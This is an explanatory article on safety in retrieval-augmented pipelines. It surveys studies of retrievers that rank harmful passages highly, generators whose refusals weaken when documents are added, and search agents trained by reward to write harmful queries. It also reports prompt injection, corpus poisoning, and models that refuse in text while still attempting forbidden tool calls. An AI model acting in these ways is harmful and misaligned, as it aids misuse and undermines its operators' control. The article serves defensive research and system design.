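# Should embedding models, rerankers and other non-generative components carry safety behavior?

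## What do embedding models, rerankers and tool routers do, and what could safety mean for them?

An AI assistant that answers from a company's files or from the web is usually a chain of several models, and often only the last one writes anything. An embedding model (or embedder) turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content lie close together. A retriever scores stored items against a question, often by comparing these lists, and returns the few that score highest. A reranker, which is slower but more exact, puts the retrieved items into a better order. If the assistant can act as well as answer, a tool router chooses which tools are available to it for a task. The generator, a language model, then reads the selected items and tool descriptions and writes the answer or chooses the action. Answering with documents fetched in this way is usually called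 retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Developers have mostly taught refusal to the generator alone. But safety behavior also includes anything else a component does to prevent harm, such as withholding an item, ranking it lower, flagging it or enforcing a permission. A builder could use a single checkpoint, where one component makes the safety decision for the whole pipeline. Or they could put several safeguards in different places so that one failure does not cause harm, which security engineers call defense in depth. The choice depends a good deal on what each component takes in and what it can output.

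Developers use non-generative components because they are fast and cheap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists picking a tool, ordering retrieved documents and checking whether a response is safe to display among the decisions that suit such models. Roitman estimates that a specialized model can take 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a text-generating language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. A safeguard that sends every candidate document to a large language model loses much of that saving.

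### From question to search results

A housing association might have an assistant that searches its manuals, its tenants' files and a collection of web pages. The embedder has already turned each stored document into a vector, which is a list of numbers. When a tenant asks how to fix a stiff front-door lock, the same embedder turns the question into a vector too. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, part of the manual for a commercial search service, shows a short question converted into 1,536 numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes open models whose vectors contain 1,024 to 4,096 numbers.

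The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a document vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. What remains depends only on the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, −1 when they point in opposite directions. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the whole retrieval step in one line:

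R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }, for i = 1, …, N

Here E is the embedder, σ is a similarity function such as the cosine, and D is the collection of N documents. Top_k keeps the k documents with the highest similarity values. Comparing the query with every stored vector gives the exact result but takes a lot of computation on a large collection. As Microsoft explains, a service can instead follow a graph that links neighboring vectors, which is faster but may miss a few of the nearest documents.

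A toy version uses two numbers per vector and three documents: a guide to maintaining locks, (4, 3); a burglar's guide to opening them, (3, 4); and a bread recipe, (0, −2). The tenant's question has the vector (1, 0), which has length 1, and the maintenance guide's vector has length 5, so their similarity is (1 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (1 × 5) = 0.80. The table also includes a question about an old song contest, which none of the documents answers, and one from somebody who wants to break into a flat.

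| Question | Vector | Maintenance guide | Burglar's guide | Bread recipe | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a stiff lock | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Maintenance guide, burglar's guide |
| Old song contest | (−1, 0) | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.00 | Bread recipe, burglar's guide |
| Breaking into a flat | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.80 | Burglar's guide, maintenance guide |

### Why top-k search has no refusal

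With k = 2, the retriever always returns two documents. For the song-contest question, it returns a bread recipe and a burglar's guide, because those are the nearest of three distant items. For the would-be burglar's request, it returns the burglar's guide first, with a perfect score. The retriever is working as designed in both cases. It outputs only a list of items with scores, and no score means that the request should go unanswered. Microsoft warns its customers that full-scale vector search also returns k results for nonsensical or off-topic queries, whereas a keyword search returns nothing when the collection lacks the term.

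Ordinary training does not put harm into the scores either. Zhang and colleagues organized their training data as records that each hold a query, a relevant document and several irrelevant ones. In slightly simplified form, the quantity that training drives down for each record is

−log ( e^(s(q, d⁺)/t) / Z )

where s is cosine similarity, d⁺ is the relevant document, t is a constant, and Z adds up the same exponential for the relevant document and its competitors. The number falls when the query moves closer to its relevant document and further from the rest. On those terms a question about burglary and a competent burglar's guide make a correct pair. How readily current retrievers serve such requests is a matter for measurement, which comes later.

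A builder can change the output by adding a minimum score. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, sets the number of items returned to the smaller of k and the number of items that score above the threshold, using k = 20 and a threshold of 0.35. The retriever can then return fewer than k items, or none. In the toy collection, with a threshold of 0.7, the tenant gets only the maintenance guide, the song-contest question returns nothing, and the burglar's results don't change. A minimum score removes only documents that are far from the question, and a harmful document may be very close to a harmful question.

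The threshold is a rough test even of relevance. The same score can mean different things in different systems. Microsoft's service, for example, returns 1 / (1 + cosine distance), where the distance is 1 minus the similarity, so two vectors at right angles score 0.5 rather than 0. The right cut-off also varies with the collection. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) measured the distances between all the vectors in its database, tried cut-offs at the mean and at one standard deviation above and below it, and kept the one that retrieved best.

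*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested the practice more broadly, with 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. On questions that call for logical reasoning, the top score barely separated searches that had found something relevant from searches that had not. Every retriever had an AUROC between 0.520 and 0.611, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers then simulated a pipeline that answers only the tenth of questions with the highest top scores. It got 65.8% of them right, compared with 63.5% without selection. Selecting by the gap between the best score and the 25th raised accuracy to 74.1%, so the scores do hold usable information, though little of it is in their absolute size. A fixed cut-off detects irrelevance too poorly here to be a good basis for a safety rule.

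### Reranking, generation and the tool call

The retriever sends its candidates to the reranker. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reranker follows common practice by taking ten candidates and passing the best five to the generator.

An embedder encodes the question and the document separately. The documents' vectors can therefore be stored in advance, so searching a large collection takes little compute, but each vector is fixed before anyone asks a question. A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, takes the question and the document together, so any word of the question can affect how the model processes any word of the document, and it outputs a single relevance score for the pair. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes the drawback that the system must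 compute each score when the question arrives. Rerankers therefore process tens of candidates rather than the whole collection.

The extra work of reranking can improve search results. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) tested this with 300 queries, searching 5,183 documents for evidence on scientific claims. It measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which reaches 1 when the most relevant documents fill the first ten places in the right order. Embedding search alone scored 0.641. Reranking its top 50 results raised that to 0.754 with one model and 0.780 with another.

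A language model can serve as a reranker in at least two ways. Zhang and colleagues place an instruction, the query and one document in a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer to whether the document fits. The software does not wait for a written reply. It takes the model's values for "yes" and "no" as the next word and computes

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

*Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to images and video. The other way is to show the model all the candidates at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) describes giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a numbered list of passages and asking for only their numbers, in order of relevance. Yin and colleagues use this listwise method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

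The difference between the two designs matters for safety because a reranker reads the request and the document together. In principle, it could learn that a page on opening locks suits a locksmith's question but not a burglar's. Its instruction can also define what should count as a match. But the labels Zhang and colleagues used to train their reranker record only relevance. Even if the underlying language model had learned to refuse, the software would use only the weight the model gives to two words, so it would ignore a written refusal.

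The generator then produces an answer, which Tran and colleagues write as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the question, R(q, D) is the set of retrieved documents and P is a prompt with the builder's instructions. It is the first component in this chain that can decline in words, give a reason or ask what the user has in mind.

Suppose the maintenance guide does not help and the tenant wants someone to repair the lock. The assistant now needs a tool, such as a function that books visits. *SING* (2026) defines tool retrieval as identifying which tools to expose to an agent, and notes that most methods rank tool descriptions by relevance to the request. This is the same search as before, with tools in place of documents. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* describes a working version for its Claude models. Claude writes a search, the software runs it over as many as 10,000 tool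 definitions and loads up to five matches by default, and Claude picks one and calls it. Anthropic gives two reasons for this design. The definitions from five ordinary workplace services can take up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before any work begins, and Claude chooses less well once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. The built-in search matches keywords or text patterns, so it can return nothing. A builder may substitute embedding search, which always returns k results unless something else cuts the list.

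A retrieved tool carries a different kind of risk from a retrieved document because the generator can use it to take actions. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) points out that the top-k list already defines an agent's available actions before the agent calls any tool.

### What a component that writes nothing can do

The simplest safeguard is to remove an item, such as a burglar's guide, from the results even if it scored well. A milder option is to rank it lower. If only the top five of ten candidates are passed on, moving the item from second place to eighth excludes it, but if the collection holds little else on the subject, the item will still be passed on. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* applies this kind of demotion to tools, using one score for relevance to the request and another for the risk of exposing the tool. It also adds a stricter variant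 that filters tools by rule.

A component can also flag unsafe content. The standard tool for this is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels queries, documents or answers as safe or unsafe. For instance, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a small one to detect instructions that sellers might hide in product descriptions. The builder still has to decide whether the pipeline drops a flagged item, passes it on with a warning or sends it to a person.

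Enforcing a permission is different because the decision does not depend on what the text means. In the access control that Microsoft describes, users retrieve only the results that their identity, group memberships or roles entitle them to see. The check relies on permission data that the service stored when it indexed each document, so it can be no more accurate than those data. For some sources, such as SharePoint, the indexer can collect the data automatically, and for others the builder has to supply them.

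The closest a retriever can come to refusing is to return nothing, but an empty list doesn't show the generator whether the collection lacks an answer, the threshold was too high or a filter removed something dangerous. Holdcroft and colleagues note that generators may make up answers when the retrieved documents contain nothing relevant. A capable generator may also be able to produce the harmful answer from its own training, even when the retriever returns nothing. So a retriever that can return nothing needs a generator with a rule for handling empty results.

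Suppliers sometimes act even earlier, on the training data. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), which introduces a family of embedders and a reranker, reports that the developers screened the data to remove personal information and profanity. This screening limits what the models learn from, but it doesn't enable the finished embedder to withhold a document at search time.

### Three problems that need different safeguards

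The housing association's assistant can do harm when a user asks for something harmful, when an outsider plants content for it to find, or when it shows a user something that user is not allowed to see. A safeguard for one of these cases may be useless in another, and security guidance tends to treat them separately. In its 2026 ranking of risks for language-model applications, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, put prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings further down (SC Media, 2026). The order reflects practitioners' judgment more than recorded damage; Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few incidents are on record.

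The would-be burglar is an example of what NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes as misuse enablement, in which an attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries. Every document involved may be genuine, and the user may be entitled to read them all. The problem is the purpose of the request, or content that is dangerous in anybody's hands, so a safeguard has to judge one or the other. A guard model could screen the query, the generator could refuse to answer, or the system's owner could keep burglars' guides out of the collection.

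When an attacker plants content, the user is innocent and the attacker may never address the assistant. The attacker only needs to be able to add or change something the system will retrieve, such as a public web page or a file in a shared folder. Corpus poisoning means planting documents, such as a page of false repair advice, in a searched collection to change a system's answers. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a language model will read, so that it obeys someone other than its user. The same page may do both, but they work differently. Poisoned text passes for evidence, so it can mislead a generator that faithfully follows its user. Injected instructions work because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

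Screening the tenant's question would not help here, because the question is harmless. A useful check would look at where the document came from, who could edit it, and whether it contains commands. The retriever and reranker also affect the outcome, even when nobody designed them with security in mind, because a planted page has to rank well enough to reach the generator.

Suppose the tenant's harmless question about locks retrieves a neighbor's repair file, which contains the entry code to the neighbor's flat. The file is accurate and nobody planted it, so there need not be an attacker. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with wide access that does for a user what the user has no right to do alone. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365, which exposed content from a confidential document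 that was supposed to have been deleted. A guard model that read only the question and the repair file might well approve both, because neither text shows who may open the file. That information is in the access record, which a component can apply only if the pipeline supplies the user's identity.

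## Is it enough for the language model at the end to refuse?

The generator cannot apply an access record that the pipeline never supplies, so its refusals do little to protect the neighbor's entry code. They seem far better suited to handling the would-be burglar's request, because only the generator works with the request, the retrieved documents and the answer together. Even the reranker finishes before there is an answer to check. The end-to-end argument in network engineering similarly favors putting a check where the full information is.

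Leaving safety to the generator is also convenient, because a builder has only one model to test and its supplier has usually done the safety training already. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, still responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate, while refusing harmless requests less often than most recent models.

Some evidence suggests that a check needs the request as well as the document. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired harmful requests with real web pages on the same subjects and ran them through a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. When the guard read only the page, it flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with the request. When it read the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction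 to summarize the same pages, the rate fell to 35.0%.

But having the information doesn't mean the model will use it well. Suppliers have mostly used conversations without retrieved documents to teach models to refuse, and several experiments have tested whether models still refuse when documents are added.

### Safe models with safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models. Each model answered first without documents, then twice with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, once told to use only those paragraphs and once allowed to add its own knowledge. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. Allowing the models to add their own knowledge made almost no difference.

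Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, which had refused nearly everything without it, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. It had weaknesses in 7 of 16 categories of harm without documents and in all 16 with them.

To check whether the documents caused the unsafe answers, the researchers had two models, Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B, label every retrieved paragraph. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models labeled at least one paragraph in it unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

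| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents did far more damage each time they appeared, but they appeared rarely. For Llama-3-8B the overall rate breaks down as

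0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so about four in five of its unsafe answers came from sets of documents that both judges had passed. Suppose a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe set with a safe one. The model's rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, still more than twenty times its rate without retrieval.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it used a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that refusals don't carry over because summarizing sources is too unlike the conversations used in safety training. Their guess fits another of their results, that a single retrieved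 paragraph was enough to change a model's behavior and more paragraphs generally made it worse.

The experiment probably makes harmless documents look more dangerous than they are, for two reasons. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges objected, so doubtful ones were labeled safe, although the researchers checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with the labels. The harmful questions also included requests for legal and financial advice, which a law firm's assistant might properly answer.

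The same results give some support to relying on the generator. The ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe responses remained below 1% when its documents were safe, so builders benefit from choosing a safer generator. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but it refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents and answered only 42.5% correctly, so part of its apparent safety came from failing to use the documents.

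### When the collection holds the answer

An and colleagues used whatever documents the search returned, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, then tested five small open models on a balanced set of 346 questions under four conditions. The model received no documents, a set that included the article with the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, or random articles on safe subjects such as gardening.

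The table shows accuracy, which is the share of answers that Claude Opus 4.7 judged to match the harmful reference answer. A lower number is better.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
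| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Harmfulness is the share of answers that at least two of three guard models labeled unsafe. It was lower than accuracy, but the two rose and fell together. The guards did not flag some correct answers because those answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and missed others because the model had presented the details as purely educational. An answer could also be harmful without matching the reference. By both measures, every model was least safe when its documents contained the answer.

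The guard models often disagreed with one another. Their pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. The broad pattern across the four conditions held with every judge, but any one judge's percentage, including the 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, is less reliable than the direction of the change.

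Random documents gave the safest results, which counts against the idea that any long text in the prompt is enough to weaken a model's safety training. But they are not much of a safeguard, because many of the refusals were for lack of information. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4-14B declined on ethical grounds if it had no documents, but when given pages about gardens, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. A model that declines for that reason may well answer once somebody adds a relevant page to the collection.

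### Do harmless documents raise the risk?

Both studies found that documents containing harmful material make a generator much less safe. Their results differ for documents that are merely about the same subject. An and colleagues found that these also made most of their models much less safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a clear increase in judged harmfulness in Qwen2.5-7B and a slight one in Phi-4-14B. In their other three models, harmfulness was about the same as without documents, or lower.

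The questions probably explain part of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts from specific articles, and left out requests for professional advice and requests to write harmful content. If a small model never learned a fact, a page on a related subject won't supply it. An and colleagues included requests such as one for a speech promoting climate change denial, and a harmless page about why people deny climate change contains plenty of material for such a speech.

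The choice of model matters too. Nawal and colleagues tested three of the same models as RAG-Safety-Bench and found the same pattern. They gave the models pages that argued against the harmful act or warned about it, and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 without a page to 2.90 with one. Gemma-3-12B's score barely changed, from 2.02 to 1.97, and the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.76 to 1.93, was too small to be statistically reliable. Across eight open models, the average rose from 1.80 to 2.25 with warning pages on the subject, but the increase disappeared when the pages were about something else.

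Harmless documents on a dangerous subject can weaken refusals. The size of the effect depends on the generator and on whether it has already learned the harmful answer. The harmful details in these responses often did not appear on the warning page. When Nawal and colleagues masked the subject-specific words, the models went back to refusing.

In RAG-Safety-Bench, removing the article with the answer cut Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 90.7% to 18.8%, which makes a document filter look very valuable. In the Wikipedia experiment, a perfect filter would have achieved little. These results are compatible, because the first experiment always supplied the answer before filtering, while the Wikipedia experiment supplied harmful text for about one question in twenty. A filter helps most when the collection holds dangerous material that the generator couldn't write itself. Removing a detailed guide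 to defeating one brand of lock from the housing association's files might help a great deal, but removing a general article on burglary might not, because the generator could write a similar one.

These experiments also weaken the claim that a builder need only test one component. When Nawal and colleagues gave the same models the same pages in different ways, the average score was 2.66 if the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 if it had fetched the page in an earlier, harmless turn. An and colleagues found that most adversarial prompts that had broken Llama-3-8B on its own failed once retrieval put documents into the prompt. A refusal rate measured in plain chat can therefore be too high or too low for a pipeline that uses the same model.

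### Agents that write their own searches

In a simple RAG system, the user's question is also the search query. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This gives the model more responsibility, since it can refuse, search for something safer, or break a harmful request into queries that each look harmless.

Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way, rewarding correct answers to ordinary questions. They then tested the models with harmful requests.

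Search training barely changed Qwen's refusal score, which was 91.8% before and 92.5% after, and the trained model often turned a harmful request into a safe search, for instance on the legal consequences of money laundering. But the trained models became less safe when a user got them to search before they had begun to refuse, which took only a short instruction and no access to the models' internals. Their queries then scored up to 68.6% lower on safety than those of the same models before search training, and the scores for refusal and for the safety of the whole response fell too. Many of the trained models went on to make several harmful searches in a row. Even without this instruction, the trained Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when searching the live web.

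Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. A query that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, so training favors repetition, and repeating a harmful question produces a harmful query. Their remedy changes the reward to

r = r_task − λ × max(0, h · d)

Here r_task is the usual reward for a correct answer. The vector h is the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model at the point where a search query begins, and d is a direction in the model's internal space that the researchers had linked to harmful queries. The penalty grows as h points further along d, and λ sets its strength. Adding the penalty returned search safety to its earlier level after 200 training steps with little loss of accuracy, although the training data contained only harmless questions. The researchers tested the penalty against the same trigger that had exposed the problem, so an attacker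 who knew about it might still get around it.

A builder could instead leave the agent unchanged and add a separate filter. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,732 harmful requests from three test sets. The filters used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model far larger than the agents it checked. The query filter blocked unsafe searches and the document filter removed unsafe results, but in both cases the agent could still answer.

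The paper also compares three ways of training the agent. Search-R1 rewards only correct answers. SafeSearch adds rewards for safe answers and safe queries. COMPASS, the paper's method, generates harmful multi-step searches, finds the steps where each search became risky, and trains the agent to prefer a safer step at those points. The table shows the average share of harmful responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

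| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search agent | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Search agent with query filter | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Search agent with document filter | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| Agent trained with Search-R1 | 57.8% | 43.9% |
| Agent trained with SafeSearch | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Agent trained with COMPASS | 18.0% | 14.6% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that filters give only partial protection. With either model, the query filter brought the agent's rate of harmful responses back to about that of the same model without search. The filter seems to have removed most of the harm that search added, but not the harm the model produced without search. For Qwen, which gave harmful responses to nearly half the requests even without search, only training made a large difference.

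For Llama, which started out safer, the choice is less clear. The plain agent with either filter had a lower harmful rate than the agent trained with SafeSearch. COMPASS did better than both, but COMPASS and SafeSearch had an advantage on one test set, WildTeaming, because their safety training used other requests from the same source. None of the systems combined safety training with a filter, so the comparison doesn't show whether a well-trained agent would still benefit from a filter.

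The approaches also have different drawbacks. Filtering hardly changed the agents' accuracy on ordinary questions, but it made the pipeline up to 11.6 times slower on one test set because a large model had to check material at every step. COMPASS took about 22 GPU-hours of training and needs no extra model afterwards, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a builder who rents a commercial model may not have.

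### Refusing in words while calling the tool

A refusal can also come too late. An agent's tool call and its written reply are separate outputs, and training that improves one may not change the other. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also refused in writing in the same turn.

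A late refusal may still prevent harm when a tool only reads pages, but if the tool sends a message or makes a payment, the harm may be done before anyone reads the refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested this risk with six frontier models in six regulated fields. Models that refused in their text still attempted forbidden tool calls, and 219 such cases remained even when the system prompt stressed safety. Controls outside the model reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Systems that take actions therefore need something besides the generator's own refusal that can stop a call.

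Blocking the tool call is not enough either. In the web page experiment, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it answered many of the others harmfully from its own knowledge, and its overall rate of harmful responses was 67.2%. A safeguard that monitored only tool calls would have missed most of the harmful responses.

Teaching a model to refuse in text can also improve its tool calls. The same researchers trained each of the seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, all without tools. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 to 61.5 percentage points, while the rate of harmless calls stayed at 95% or more. The other four became less willing to use the tool for harmless requests or stopped using it properly. This is a pilot result, with one training run per model, but it suggests that better refusal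 training is worthwhile even where other safeguards are needed.

### Evidence on current models

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models have generally been more resistant. When Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of warning pages on six closed models, all six became more harmful. The increase on the five-point scale was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was more than the 0.45 for the open models. In the tool-calling experiment, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests.

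Those models all predate 2026, and the evidence for newer ones comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models did, and that it was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. These results on related problems are encouraging, but they do not measure how much retrieval changes a model's answers, which requires asking the same harmful questions with and without documents.

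Outside researchers find that test hard to run on commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left these models out because sending their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service, and they have asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. Until somebody does, a builder who wants to rely on a new generator's refusals has good reason to test it in the pipeline where it will be used, with the same retriever, documents and tools.

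## Do today's retrievers help with harmful requests?

Generators are least safe when their documents contain the harmful answer. How often that happens depends partly on the retriever. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured how readily six retrievers find such documents.

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set covering cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model they describe as unaligned, write a document to answer each request. They used a guard model to check that the documents were harmful, then cut them into 1,796 short passages and mixed these into a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

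All six retrievers are embedding models. DPR and Contriever are older and smaller, while the other four are language models fine-tuned to produce vectors. For comparison, the researchers tested the retrievers on ordinary factual questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows how often the right passage came first (top 1) or among the first five (top 5).

| Retriever | Built on | Harmful requests, top 1 | Harmful requests, top 5 | Natural Questions, top 5 | TriviaQA, top 5 |
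|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Smaller encoder | 15.96% | 34.42% | 66.54% | 69.99% |
| Contriever | Smaller encoder | 50.19% | 71.92% | 66.51% | 73.14% |
| LLM2Vec | Safety-trained language model | 61.35% | 81.92% | 75.87% | 81.10% |
| Promptriever | Safety-trained language model | 49.23% | 78.08% | 73.85% | 80.24% |
| NV-Embed | Other language model | 59.04% | 78.46% | 78.84% | 82.28% |
| BGE-en-icl | Other language model | 52.69% | 78.46% | 80.66% | 83.70% |

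A pipeline that passed on the top five passages from any of the four newer retrievers would have included the one with the harmful answer for about four in five harmful requests. Within the first 100 results, DPR found that passage for 76.54% of the requests, and the other five retrievers found it for 93% to 99%. A reranker working from a list that long would usually have had the harmful answer among its candidates.

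The scoring was also strict, since it counted only the passage written for each request. The test set has 24 requests about bombs, for instance, and a passage written for one may well answer another. When the researchers counted any harmful passage, five of the six retrievers ranked one first for more than 90% of the requests, and the sixth, DPR, did so for 43.08%.

### Why safety training did not carry over

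LLM2Vec and Promptriever both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. If that training had survived, these two should have done noticeably worse on harmful requests than the other retrievers built on language models. Their average top-1 accuracy was 55.3%, against 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl. Even for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, LLM2Vec found the right passage in its first five results 75% of the time, as often as NV-Embed.

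The researchers conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval. They didn't compare either retriever with one built the same way from a model without safety training, so they could have missed a small effect. But a builder can't assume that an embedder is safe just because the model it was built from is.

The study does not test why the training failed to carry over, but one plausible explanation is that embedders don't write replies. A chat model trained to refuse tends to answer a harmful request with words such as "I can't help with that". An embedder made from such a model typically averages the model's internal states over the words of the input, so the vector mostly represents the request's content and not how the model would have replied.

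Training for relevance then gives the model no reason to keep refusals. The slope of the usual training quantity with respect to s, the similarity between a query and its relevant document, is

−(1 − p) / t, where p = e^(s(q, d⁺)/t) / Z

Here p is the relevant document's share of the total Z, and t is a constant. The slope stays negative until p reaches 1, so training keeps pulling the request and document together, whether or not they are harmful. To "refuse", a retriever would have to place a burglar's request far from a burglary guide, which the formula penalizes whenever such a pair appears in the training data. Even without such pairs, the model learns to match requests to answers in general, and this can extend to burglary.

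Later training can weaken refusals even in models that still write text. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples to later fine-tuning doesn't reliably preserve safety. It hypothesizes that refusals are easy to overwrite because they are only weakly connected to the rest of what a model writes.

Relevance labels can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up, *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha et al., 2026), an overlapping group built embedders from Qwen-3 chat models without such labels. The 8-billion-parameter version still found the right passage in its first five results for 54.2% of the same 520 requests. When the researchers trained it to represent the chat model's likely reply, which for a harmful request is often a refusal, the figure fell to 45.0% while ordinary retrieval held steady. This fits the idea that an embedder usually doesn't represent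 the reply, and it suggests that an embedder can still draw on the parent model's refusals.

An embedder might keep its parent model's ability to recognize harm and become less safe because of it. If the vectors for a harmful request and a harmful passage both encode that the text is dangerous, that shared feature brings them closer together. This is speculation, but it would fit one result. The two retrievers with safety-trained parents were the most likely of the six to rank a harmful passage first, at 99.04% and 99.42%.

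### A safety defect or good search?

A low score on harmful requests is a sign of safety only if the same retriever does well on ordinary questions. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy treat a lower score as safer, which makes DPR the safest of the six retrievers, but one that returned passages at random would rank as even safer. Even when a retriever does well on ordinary questions, its low score on harmful requests may have another cause. DPR scored about half as high on harmful requests as on ordinary questions, although nobody had trained it to refuse anything.

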